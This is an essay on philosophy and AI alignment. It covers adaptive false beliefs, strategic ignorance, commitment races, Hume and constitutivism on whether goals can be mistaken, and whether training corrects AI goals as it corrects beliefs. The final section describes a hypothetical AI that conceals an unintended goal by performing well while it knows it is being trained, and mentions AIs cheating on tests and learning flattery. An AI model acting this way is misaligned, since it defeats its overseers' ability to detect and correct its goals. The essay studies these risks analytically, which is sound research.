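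McKay and Dennett also reject the best-known candidate, self-deception. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because liars who believe their own lies are harder to detect. One objection is that a liar who knows where the food really is can go and eat it, provided he doesn't give himself away, but one who believes his own lie can't. They also know of no direct evidence for the theory, and cite an early study by McKay and others in which people who deceived themselves more were, if anything, less likely to be trusted.

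Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, add that Trivers does not explain why anyone believes sincere boasts, given how common self-deception is. According to the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, they argue that other people find overconfidence credible because it gets the overconfident into trouble. A strong dislike of losses, which others rarely notice, keeps the overconfident from taking fatal risks. If this is right, someone who secretly knew her limits could avoid the trouble and still impress people. But if many people managed this, confidence would stop being a sign of ability, so secretly knowing one's limits is an advantage only while it is fairly rare. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) models the two strategies together and describes bluffing as a clear but risky advantage,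 while overconfidence can harm the overconfident.

Only *positive illusions* pass McKay and Dennett's test. These are flattering beliefs about oneself, one's prospects and one's family, such as most drivers' belief that they drive better than average. The strongest evidence concerns health. In a study from the late 1980s of gay men who had had AIDS for about a year, those who realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months sooner than those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, self-reported health and number of symptoms. The men who accepted death may still have sensed something about their condition that these measures missed. But other studies have linked flattering self-assessments to milder physical reactions to stress, which may be how such beliefs could prolong life.

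Good's theorem fails here because the belief changes the facts. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* compares lotteries that belief can't affect with lotteries that it can. Feeling lucky has no effect on dice, but people who expect to do well in a negotiation or a job interview persist longer and do better. Sometimes an accurate belief would have the same effect, since a candidate's confidence might help her succeed and so make her expectation correct. In other cases only a false belief would help. McKay and Dennett suggest that an athlete may need to believe she will win gold to have any chance of winning silver.

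The patient who thinks he will live needs a calmer body, and he can calm it only by believing that he will recover. He has nobody to deceive, so keeping the truth to himself would not help. McKay and Dennett conclude that evolution had to "misinform the whole organism" to achieve this effect. An agent that could reduce its stress response directly, or persist at a difficult task without expecting success, could have the benefit without the belief.

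In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett report that some critics doubted there was convincing evidence for any adaptive misbelief, while others thought such misbelief was obviously widespread. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that the evidence on optimism does not fit error management theory well and partly contradicts it.

### False beliefs about payoffs

An error can also spread when it harms the individual who makes it. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated 500 agents on a network, each with three neighbours. Neighbours repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In both versions of the game, two cooperators got 1 each and two defectors got 0. When one agent defected and the other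 cooperated, the defector got 1.3 and the cooperator −0.3 in the milder version, and 1.9 and −0.9 in the harsher one.

The agents did not know the real payoffs. Each inherited beliefs about them from its parent, with occasional small changes, and learned from experience how often its neighbours cooperated. It then chose whatever seemed best according to those beliefs. The real payoffs determined which agents' offspring replaced the agents that died. In the harsh version, most agents evolved roughly correct beliefs about the payoffs and defected. In the mild version, most evolved beliefs that made cooperation the only sensible choice, and none had correct beliefs. They cooperated because they misunderstood their own interests, and as a group they did much better than the agents in the harsh version.

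Kaznatcheev and colleagues point out that an agent in the mild version that suddenly saw the real payoffs could exploit its neighbours and do better for a while. So accurate belief would still help a selfish agent, at least in the short term. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises the same payoffs we use to measure its success. These agents maximise payoffs as they see them, but their evolutionary success is measured by how many descendants they have. Those descendants live next to one another, so a lineage of cooperators can do well.

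Different goals could produce the same cooperation without false beliefs. Suppose an agent in the mild version knows all the payoffs but gives its neighbour's payoff a quarter of the weight of its own. If its neighbour cooperates, it values cooperating at 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and defecting at 1.3 − 0.075 = 1.225. If its neighbour defects, it values cooperating at −0.3 + 0.325 = 0.025 and defecting at 0. It should cooperate either way, so its concern for its neighbour makes a false belief unnecessary, whereas the strange desire in Plantinga's story of the tiger made up for one. Kaznatcheev and colleagues allow that their agents could inherit an emotional bias, such as a dislike of inequality, rather than a mistaken belief. We can't tell from their simulation which it is, because only the agents' choices affect who survives. So we can't conclude that even these agents need false beliefs to cooperate.

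### Gaining from not knowing

The agents so far have been mistaken, but an agent can also gain without any error, by having no opinion. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The courier's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
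| She goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the other driver has to commit first. If he knows that the courier will see his choice, he will go straight and get 4, because she will then swerve to get 1 rather than 0.

If he knows that she can't see his move, he can no longer count on this. Let p be the probability that he swerves. Swerving is then worth 3p + (1 − p) to her, and going straight is worth 4p. When p is one half, both are worth 2. The same is true for him, so if each swerves half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy. In this *symmetric mixed equilibrium*, being unable to see doubles the courier's payoff from 1 to 2. But there are two other equilibria, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, and she still gets only 1 in the one where she swerves.

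The theorem assumes that getting information doesn't change the facts. That assumption fails again here, because the other driver's choice depends on whether he thinks she will see it. If she can see his move but he thinks she can't, he will still swerve half the time. She can then go straight when he swerves and swerve when he doesn't, for an average payoff of 2.5. She would do even better if she could visibly lock her steering wheel before he commits to a move.

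| The courier's position | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He knows she will see his move | 1 | 4 |
| He knows she can't see it | 2 | 2 |
| She can see it, but he thinks she can't | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| He knows she has already bound herself to go straight | 4 | 1 |

So ignorance can help an agent in this game only if it can neither keep a secret nor bind itself. This would apply to an agent whose beliefs others could inspect, since it could not hide what it knew. Capability may even be a disadvantage, because a driver known for excellent eyesight will struggle to convince anyone that she can't see.

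### Keeping a secret from one's later self

Sometimes the other party is the same person at a later time. In 2000, the economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti described an agent that avoids free information because its future self would misuse it. The agent gives extra weight to the present, so its preferences change as a temptation approaches.

For example, suppose the courier will have the chance to smoke next week. Smoking would give her 4 units of pleasure at the time and do either 6 or 12 units of harm years later, depending on her genes. She thinks the two amounts of harm are equally likely. She counts anything in the future at half its value. Today, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so she discounts them equally and wants to smoke only if the expected harm is below 4. Next week, the pleasure will be immediate and she will discount only the harm, so she will smoke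 if the expected harm is below 8.

If she learns nothing, she will expect 9 units of harm next week and won't smoke. Suppose someone offers her a free genetic test. If it shows that the harm would be 12, she still won't smoke. If it shows 6, she will, since 4 is more than half of 6. From today's point of view, smoking would then leave her 2 units worse off than not smoking (leaving out the discount, which applies equally to the benefit and the harm). On average, the test therefore leaves her 1 unit worse off. It can only make her worse off, because the only result that would change her behaviour would lead her to smoke when smoking still does her more harm than good.

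Good's theorem assumes that an agent has the same utilities when it learns as when it chooses. The courier's utilities change in between, so she is in effect giving information to someone with different goals. Not all changes of preference have this effect. In a Tanner Lecture, Schelling points out that someone who is absorbed in a laboratory all week and goes to the mountains at the weekend changes moods without being in conflict with herself.

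The courier's ignorance involves no false belief, since she is right to be unsure. She can't learn the result and keep it from her future self, who will have her memories. But she wouldn't need to stay ignorant if she had another way to restrain herself. If she could arrange today that nobody will sell her cigarettes next week, the test would do no harm. If there were also some chance that smoking would do her only 2 units of harm, she would want to take the test before deciding whether to make the arrangement. A more capable agent would still need to avoid information if its preferences changed in this way and it couldn't bind itself, and a better memory would make the problem worse.

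### Commitment races

Locking her steering wheel worked so well for the driver in the game of chicken because she did it first. The other driver would also like to lock his first, so each has a reason to commit quickly, without checking whether the other has already committed. Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem the *commitment race* in 2019. He worried that AI systems able to modify themselves might bind themselves too early, with disastrous results.

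Suppose that checking takes the courier just long enough for the other driver to lock his wheel if he hasn't already done so. If she checks, she will face a driver who can't turn, and will get 1. If she locks her own wheel without checking, she gets 4 if she is first and 0 if he had already locked his. If q is the probability that he had, her expected payoff is 4(1 − q), which is more than 1 as long as q is below 75%. She should therefore be willing to lock her wheel even if she thinks this will probably cause a crash. If the other driver reasons the same way, they may both lock their wheels.

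The information isn't free in Good's sense, because she has to give up the chance to go first in order to get it. Even if she could hide what she knows, she would still have lost the time. Better eyesight might not help either. If she can predict other agents, she may learn what they will do just by thinking about them, and if they know this, they can commit themselves and rely on her to foresee it and give way. She might then want to commit before thinking the matter through.

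The courier can reduce the danger by committing to a rule instead of an action. Suppose she can bind herself to do whatever the other driver does, and he knows it. He then gets 0 if he goes straight and 3 if he swerves, so he will swerve, and both will get 3. She now needs to see his move, so good eyesight has become an advantage. But she has to commit to the rule before he locks his wheel, because if he has already locked it, following the rule will kill them both. An exception for drivers who have already locked their wheels would prevent the crash, but it would also give him a reason to lock his.

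A highly capable agent could therefore still gain by deciding how to act before it learns certain facts. There are few such facts, and the agent would not need to believe anything false. The courier may gain from not knowing what the other driver has done, but not from being wrong about the width of the road.

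## Whether goals have a standard comparable to truth

A courier and an arsonist who share a map can both be wrong about a street, but philosophers disagree about whether either could be wrong to want what they want. Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that neither could. He thought an idea is true if it agrees with the thing it copies, but a passion, his word for desires and emotions, copies nothing. On his view, anger is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it has nothing to agree or disagree with.

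Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. In both cases, he says, the mistake is in the person's judgment and not in the passion. For example, a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. In Hume's view, if a person has made no such mistake, it is not contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, or to ruin himself to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort.

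An arsonist's desire for a fire is about a fire, so Hume overstated his case when he compared passions to a person's height, which isn't about anything. But wanting a fire is different from representing that there is one, so the desire still can't be false.

Hume also argued that reasoning cannot motivate anyone by itself. People use it to learn what causes what, which makes no difference to someone who cares about neither the cause nor the effect. If reasoning can't produce a motive, it can't oppose one either. Hume thought people believe otherwise because they mistake calm desires, such as kindness to children, for reason. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a similar view, that reasoning can change a desire only if the reasoning starts partly from another desire. For example, an arsonist might talk himself out of burning a mill because he also wants to stay out of prison. Sinhababu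 does not think this must be true of every possible agent.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argued for a similar conclusion from direction of fit. He held that anyone with a motive has a goal, that having a goal means being in a mental state that the world must fit, and that such a state is a desire. He also held that no belief could be a desire with the same content, because that single state would have to both disappear and persist when the person saw that the content was false. Smith also thought that people can believe something is right without being motivated to do it. His evidence was that depression can remove people's motivation without changing their view of what is worth doing.

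Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, replies that one state could have both directions of fit if they concerned different things. Someone might give up her belief that adultery is wrong if she met a convincing argument against it, but until then the belief could dispose her to be faithful. So the argument from direction of fit does not prove that belief and motivation are separable, and much depends on cases like depression, in which people seem to keep their moral beliefs but lose the motivation to act on them.

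Some desires could be better than others even if Smith is right that nobody acts without a desire. Smith himself thinks final goals are open to rational criticism.

### Constraints on form

According to Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), people's final goals can be criticized if they are not suitably general or do not form a coherent and unified set. The table gives examples of these and related constraints.

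| Constraint | An arsonist who violates it | An arsonist who satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences must not go in a circle | Would rather burn the mill than the barn, the barn than the depot, and the depot than the mill | Ranks them mill, barn, depot |
| Effort must match the strength of goals | Cares most about the mill but works only on the barn, though both are equally easy to burn | Works on the mill |
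| Goals must be suitably general | Wants to burn one of two buildings that he thinks are exactly alike, and not the other | Wants to burn both |
| Motives must match what pleases him in imagination | Loves to imagine a fire but would do nothing to start one | Loves to imagine a fire and buys matches |
| Goals must survive his own reflection | Wishes on reflection that he did not want fires | Is glad that he wants them |

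An arsonist with circular preferences would pay a little to exchange a chance to burn the depot for a chance to burn the barn, then pay again to get the mill, and again to get the depot back. He would lose money and end up with the chance he started with. But avoiding this hardly restricts what he can want. If he prefers one building in each pair, there are eight possible sets of preferences among the three, and only two are circular. The other six are the possible rankings, and each building comes first in two of them.

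The demand for generality comes closer to restricting the content of goals. It might count against Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street has defended him, for reasons discussed in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She points out that if his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day, his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict. But if he remained indifferent all day, they would not be, and his preferences would be merely strange.

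In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that ideal reasoners would all end up with the same final goals, because argument would improve their beliefs about what is desirable and their desires would follow. He now thinks this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises and reject them for reasons that each finds satisfactory. Shinger ends up with a utilitarian's desires and Shcanlon with a contractualist's. Smith could say which of them started from bad premises only if he already knew what is desirable, which the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish.

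If two couriers have coherent maps that disagree about Mill Street, they can settle the disagreement by going there to look. Smith says that truth keeps beliefs from being arbitrary, but that it is not obvious what could do the same for desires.

### From the aim of belief to an aim of action

In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman proposed that action has a constitutive aim, modelled on the aim of belief. On his view, an action succeeds by achieving its aim, as a belief does by being true, and a reason for an action is something that indicates it will succeed. *Constitutivists* hold that norms for action come from the nature of agency, but they disagree about what action aims at. Proposals include self-understanding, power and the good.

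Goals might be subject to standards because agents have to choose which ones to pursue. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Velleman thinks a drive for self-understanding influences which desires people act on and how they fit them together. On this view, an arsonist who could make no sense of his fires would have some reason to do something else, but one who has always loved fires, and understands why, would have reason to continue. So even if Velleman is right that action aims at self-understanding, that aim may support different goals in different people.

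The analogy with belief also requires that some actions fail by the standard for actions. Silverstein (2016) objects in *Teleology and Normativity* that Christine Korsgaard's version of constitutivism has nothing corresponding to a false belief, which is fully a belief but entirely incorrect. In her view, the function of action is to make someone a unified agent. Behaviour that completely fails to do this is not an action at all, just as Aristotle thought that an axe that cannot chop is not really an axe. Korsgaard answers that behaviour can be an action to a greater or lesser degree. Silverstein replies that the worse an action is, the less her standard then applies to it. Velleman's version has less trouble here, because people can aim at something and fail to achieve it.

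### Why be an agent?

David Enoch objected in 2006 that no constitutive aim could give people reasons by itself. Someone who moves chess pieces around without trying to win is not really playing chess, but this gives him no reason to try to win. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is constitutive of agency. If told that he isn't really acting, the shmagent can say that he is happy with "shmactions". A constitutivist would need to give him a reason to be an agent, and Enoch thinks this reason would have to come from somewhere other than the aim.

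Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it includes every other activity, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up are all exercises of agency. Second, people can step outside chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent is still weighing reasons, as agents do. So a shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent is already an agent. Agents can deliberately stop being agents, for example by taking a sleeping pill, but they exercise their agency in doing so.

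Enoch suggests that the shmagent might take part in agency only under protest, without accepting its aim as his own. Ferrero answers that someone who goes through the motions of chess at gunpoint isn't really playing, whereas someone who pretends to act is still doing something intentionally. He accepts that some beings could be truly indifferent to the aims of agency, but he says they can't challenge constitutivism any more than a parrot could by reciting Enoch's objection.

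This is a good reply to a shmagent who wants to argue, but it does not explain why an inescapable aim gives anyone reasons. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* illustrates Enoch's point with someone who invents a game of stealing food from children and finds that he can't stop playing. He still seems to have no reason to steal the food. The paper nevertheless defends constitutivism by denying that anyone needs a reason to be an agent. Things are red because of how their surfaces reflect light, not because of some further red thing. Similarly, people might have reasons because of facts about agency, without having a further reason to be agents. Constitutivists would still have to show how an aim makes something a reason.

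In *What's in an Aim?*, Singh doubts that constitutivists can explain the authority of norms if an aim is just a goal. Success would then just be getting what one was trying to get. If every agent shares the goal, this explains why the standard applies to everyone, but not why it has authority over anyone. Constitutivists could add that people ought to try to achieve their goals, but they would then be assuming a norm instead of explaining where norms come from. Singh also points out that Velleman modeled the aim of action on the aim of belief, but has stopped treating the aim of belief as a goal. Singh's own solution is to treat constitutive aims as commitments.

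Another problem is that the features of agency that are hardest to escape seem to restrict final goals very little. Ferrero describes agency as the capacity to respond to reasons and to give and ask for them. An arsonist can do all of this, and Ferrero does not try to show that particular norms follow. An aim such as self-understanding might guide people's choice of goals more, but it is easier to imagine a skilled planner who lacks that aim.

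Smith now tries to derive more from the idea of agency. He ranks agents by how reliably they do what they have most reason to do. Even a rational agent is unreliable in this sense if his later self may undo his plans or other people may stop him. Smith therefore says that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents. Each wants everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere with anyone. These desires would count against burning down other people's buildings.

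The difficulty is that an arsonist's plans would be safer if *other people* did not want to interfere with him, whatever he wanted himself. Smith answers that anyone who lacks the desire not to interfere can be criticized, because an ideal agent can rely on others only if they too have reason not to interfere. This might describe ideal agents well as a group, but the arsonist could accept it and still ask why he should want to be one.

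### What giving up a goal costs

Enoch's question also applies to belief. Why should an agent have beliefs, rather than similar states that are not regulated for truth? Enoch thinks that what is constitutive of belief cannot answer this either, but there is a practical answer. States that are regulated for truth help an agent achieve his goals, even when those goals change. An arsonist who depends on a map is more likely to succeed if he has such states, and the same is true after he takes a drug that turns him into a courier.

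| Final goal | States that guide action | Fires started | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Regulated for truth | 10 | 0 |
| Fires | Not regulated for truth | 2 | 0 |
| Deliveries | Regulated for truth | 0 | 10 |
| Deliveries | Not regulated for truth | 0 | 2 |

If he gives up the truth-regulated states, he gets eight fewer fires if he wants fires, or eight fewer deliveries if he wants deliveries. So he has reason to keep them whichever goal he has. If he keeps them but changes his goal from fires to deliveries, he gets ten fewer fires, which is a loss by the standard of his old goal, and ten more deliveries, which is a gain by the standard of his new one.

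So an agent does lose something by giving up a final goal, and the arsonist has good reason to refuse the drug. But a courier has just as good a reason to refuse a drug that would make her an arsonist. The loss gives each of them a reason to keep their current goal, but it isn't a reason to prefer either goal over the other.

An agent needs *some* final goal, since without one it could not succeed at anything. Some goals are also harder to achieve than others. An arsonist risks arrest, which may persuade him to stop if he also wants to stay out of prison, but gives him reason only to be careful if fires are all he wants. Outside standards, such as the number of descendants an agent leaves, can also favour particular goals, such as caring about one's neighbour. But an agent that wants something else has not made a mistake by failing to maximise its descendants.

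### If some things are worth wanting

Realists about value think there are facts about what is worth wanting that don't depend on what anyone wants. A desire could then be mistaken without being false. Singh suggests that fear has a standard of this kind, because a fear is correct if its object is dangerous. According to Smith, Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of reasons similarly implies that a desire is correct if its object is desirable. On that account, an arsonist who wants fires for their own sake has an incorrect desire unless fires are desirable in themselves. The constitutive reading of the asymmetry claim would then be wrong about desires.

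A completely accurate and comprehensive world model would include such facts. But a capable agent's world model might not, because it may leave out facts that don't affect the agent's success. An arsonist may need to predict what witnesses will say about arson, which requires knowing what they think of it but doesn't require knowing whether they are right.

Suppose someone who wants fires knows that they are not worth wanting. This knowledge will change his goal only if it motivates him, and there is some reason to think it would. People who become convinced that eating meat is wrong often become less willing to eat it. Smith thinks that coherence requires people's desires to match their beliefs about what is desirable, so an ideal reasoner who changed such a belief would also change the desire.

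Bromwich goes further and argues that *all* beliefs can motivate people without a separate desire. She imagines Margot, a researcher who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. Margot shakes her head when a colleague asks if she knew this, and later says she didn't realise any marine turtles were at risk. She has no wish to deceive anyone. It is hard to make sense of the claim that she believes flatbacks are endangered, since she doesn't act, think or feel as though it were true. By similar reasoning, if someone says that fires are not worth starting but isn't at all reluctant to start them, perhaps he doesn't really believe it.

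However, what a belief disposes people to do usually depends on what they want. An arsonist who believes that there is timber in Canal Street will go there, while a courier with the same belief may have no interest in going. Even Margot would probably need some desire to help before her belief led her to answer her colleague's question.

Unlike beliefs, final goals also seem able to persist after a person concludes against having them. Wald (2015), in *Transparency and Reasons for Belief*, argues that weakness of will is impossible in deliberation about belief. But an arsonist who concludes that fires are not worth wanting may still want them.

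Smith's coherence requirement allows for this, because it implies that such an arsonist is irrational, not that he is impossible. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argues that Smith has not shown even this much for moral beliefs. Smith also accepts that some perverse people do things for the very reasons they think count against doing them.

Bromwich answers Smith's example of depression by citing research in which depressed people had irrational thoughts and an unreasonably negative view of themselves, their surroundings and their future. So they may not fully believe or understand that they ought to do something. She is right that Smith only asserted that their judgment was intact. But someone could be far too pessimistic about her own future and still understand that she ought to help a friend.

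The *amoralist*, who says he knows arson is wrong but doesn't care, is a harder case for Bromwich because he need not be depressed or confused. She could say he does not really believe arson is wrong. But he might still know exactly how fires harm people, follow every moral argument and answer every moral question correctly. If he lacks the belief only because moral beliefs must motivate, he can have all this knowledge and keep the same goal.

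## The argument that reality corrects beliefs but not goals

The orthogonality thesis allows for a highly intelligent agent whose final goal is to set fires, but it does not predict what kind of agent a company will get when it trains an AI. If training corrected final goals as reliably as it corrects beliefs, such an agent would still be possible, but nobody would build one by accident.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, separates these issues in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He takes orthogonality to show only that AI systems are not *automatically* nice. He argues separately that alignment, or giving a system the goals its makers intend, is very difficult with existing methods. This second claim depends on the training reading of the asymmetry, which holds that training tends to correct a capable agent's beliefs but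 does not determine its goals. Barnett and Gillen also rely on something like this reading in *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024). They expect an AI that can automate large scientific projects to pursue goals, and they call training by behaviour an "incredibly imprecise way to specify goals".

### Two versions of the argument

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that some questions have roughly one right answer, whoever is asking, such as what the environment is like and how to find out about it. A system with a false belief or a bad method of forming beliefs makes wrong predictions, and then "reality hits back". Gradient descent can repair the method, and the repair will fit in with everything else the system uses to predict. But there is no single right final goal, because an agent could reflect on any of a great many goals and find no reason to give it up. Nothing similar corrects a goal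 that fits the loss function on the training cases but would lead to bad results in other cases.

He also thinks complicated thinking machinery works because of a fairly simple structure, and that this is why human intelligence, which evolved on the savannah, could get people to the Moon. He sees no equally simple core of alignment for training to find, so he expects an AI's capabilities to keep working in new situations where its alignment fails.

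Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave another version in 2023, during a debate about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, by Matthew Barnett (2023), had started the debate. (He is not the Barnett of *Misalignment and Catastrophe*.) Barnett accepted that MIRI's researchers had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values. But they had also said it would be hard to specify a function that evaluates outcomes as people would, and GPT-4 could already identify good outcomes about as well as an average person. He concluded that this part of the problem was easier than they had claimed. He did not argue that GPT-4 *cared* about good outcomes.

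Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #33*, quotes replies from Yudkowsky and Bensinger. Yudkowsky said that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Bensinger thought preferences would be harder because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI must reason well to understand psychology, astrophysics or economics, so a defect that stops it learning one of these will probably affect the others too. But an AI that cares less about human welfare need not be any worse at predicting stars or prices. Bensinger concluded that developers can get accurate beliefs by training for good performance on almost any wide range of tasks, but have to aim at the right preferences directly.

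He later added that getting half of a goal right does not help with the other half. An AI with half the skills it needs will tend to want the rest, because they would help with whatever it is doing. But if its makers want it to fill the universe with diamonds and only manage to make it like carbon, it is under no extra pressure to prefer diamonds to graphite, another form of carbon.

### What a loss function can settle

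We can make "reality hits back" exact with *logarithmic loss*, the measure of error that language models usually learn to reduce in pre-training. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q that the north bridge will be open. Her loss is −ln q if it is open and −ln(1 − q) if it is shut, so she loses a lot by being confident and wrong. If the bridge is really open 70% of the time, her expected loss is

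−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Reported probability | Expected loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

The slope of this expression is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if reporting the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. Anyone who wants a low loss should report 0.7, whether she hopes the bridge is open or shut.

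Now suppose two final goals lead to the same action in every situation that comes up in training. Agents with either goal will earn the same reward, as long as the reward depends only on what they do. The trainers therefore can't separate the two goals by designing a better reward of this kind. They need a situation in which the goals lead to different actions.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in 2022 with the simple video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still got past the obstacles and monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

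| What the agent pursues | Coin at the far end, as in training | Coin somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| The far end | Gets the coin | Runs past the coin |

Such a simple agent may have a habit of going right rather than a goal. Either way, its skills carried over to the new levels, but it used them for something the researchers had not intended. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

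### Whether training penalises wrong goals

One participant in the 2023 discussion objected that a loss function penalises wrong preferences too. If trainers reward an AI for doing the right thing in half of its training examples, bad preferences will increase its loss as much as false beliefs will. Trainers can also correct a half-right goal by giving more detailed feedback as the AI improves. For example, an AI may have learned never to lie, but not that it may lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding. It will lose points on any example where that exception matters.

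This is correct about any goal that affects what the AI does in training. An arsonist who lights fires during training will lose points for it. Bensinger's answer concerns goals that the AI's behavior in training doesn't reveal. He imagined an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes it will calculate more of them if it makes diamonds, perhaps because it has worked out that its programmers want diamonds. It will make diamonds just as eagerly as an AI that wants them for their own sake, so training will not select against it.

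This AI resembles Plantinga's hominid, whose strange desires compensated for his false beliefs. The hominid needed a different desire for each thing he dealt with, but the AI can compensate for its goal in every task with the single belief that doing well in training will serve that goal. This belief may well be true, so training that gives the AI a more accurate picture of its own situation may make its goal harder to detect.

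This is a better reason than proper scoring to think that goals are harder to correct than beliefs, but it applies only to an AI that understands it is being trained and cares about what happens afterwards. The CoinRun agent didn't understand that it was being trained, and it could keep pursuing the far end during training only because nobody had moved the coin.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay written at the company Goodfire AI, argues that training can favour the wrong goal. An AI with something like human empathy might stop to wonder whether solving millions of maths problems is the best use of its time. An AI that cares only about the next problem would waste less time and get a better score. Similarly, if raters reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, an AI that values sincerity will lose points. The essay concludes that an aligned AI would probably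 not get the best score in training, and that its trainers might not recognise aligned behaviour.

If so, the objector was right that training puts pressure on goals, but it pushes them towards what the trainers reward, which may differ from what they meant to reward. Yudkowsky makes the same point about human raters, who make predictable mistakes. An AI that predicts their ratings perfectly will also predict which bad answers they will rate highly.

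Mistakes in training design are less of a problem for capabilities than for goals. In an example from *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, someone means to train a model on weather records but accidentally uses the Spanish Wikipedia. The model will be poor at reciting weather records, but it will know more than before. Even an AI that learns to cheat on its tests may become cleverer by doing so. By contrast, accidentally rewarding flattery doesn't produce anything as useful as honesty.

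### Beliefs that training leaves open

The comparison between the forecaster and the CoinRun agent is unfair in one respect, because training tested her belief about the bridge but not the agent's goal. An agent that avoided the coin would have done badly in training too. A forecaster can also have false beliefs that training never tests. Suppose that the bridge was open on each of 1,000 training days, all of them dry. She might believe that the bridge is always open, or that it is open except in floods. Both beliefs lead to the same predictions on dry days, so they have the same logarithmic loss, just as the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the far end earned the same reward in CoinRun training.

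When several solutions fit the training data equally well, neural networks tend to learn a simple one. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that this helps with beliefs because the world is in a sense simple, so the simplest program that fits the data will describe it fairly well. There is no similar reason to expect the simplest goal that fits the data to be the intended one.

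A better world model would not solve this problem. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger points out that once a model represents the world well, it needs little extra information to pick out any goal within it. The right goal becomes simpler to specify, but so do the wrong ones. The outcome depends on how simple the right goal is compared with the others that fit the training data.

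Simplicity usually favours true beliefs, but not always. "The bridge is always open" is simpler than "the bridge is open except in floods", but false. If the forecaster learns the simpler rule, she is in the same position as the CoinRun agent until there is a flood.

Then she will find barriers across the bridge and give up the rule. By contrast, when the CoinRun agent runs past a coin, nothing it observes is evidence that it should have had the coin as its goal. Later observations can show a belief to be false, but not a final goal.

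*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* illustrates the difference with a model that has learned to calculate logarithms, but has also picked up a habit of starting the answer with a 2. When it uses one of these answers to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong. The model can trace the error to the logarithm and ignore its habit next time, without help from its trainers. A model might also learn to value both seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the second desire and dislike it, but it may instead decide that it dislikes being nice, or combine the two desires into something new. Its choice depends on what it already wants, because it has no failed simulation from which to learn which desire was the mistake.

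This is a good answer, but it does not guarantee that an agent will correct all its false beliefs. The agent must be able to learn from what it observes after training. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, pointed out that a person who realises something makes no sense can permanently stop believing it, whereas the language models of the time could build on such a discovery only within the text they were processing. The agent must also make the relevant observations. A courier who never crosses the river won't discover her mistakes about the far bank. Finally, the error must not keep the agent from recognising evidence against it. If the courier thinks all barriers are a trick, she won't learn anything from the ones on the bridge.

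Some questions are hard to settle by observation. Software can check for checkmate or verify a mathematical proof, but there is no comparable test for macroeconomics, military strategy or moral philosophy. Byrnes argues that people can still make progress by *discernment*, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, and he notes that they developed modern mathematics without any proof-checking software. He sees some truth in the cynical reply that the fields without clear tests are exactly the ones that are a mess, but he thinks it is much too strong.

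If discernment can correct beliefs without new evidence, it might correct goals too, since people also ask whether their values fit together. But coherence rules out few goals, while beliefs about the economy must also match what later happens to prices.

The answer from later observations also leaves out that further training can change goals. If the CoinRun agent kept training after the researchers moved the coin, it would get no reward for running to the end of the level and would probably learn to look for the coin instead. The missing reward would change the agent's goal without being evidence that the old goal was false.

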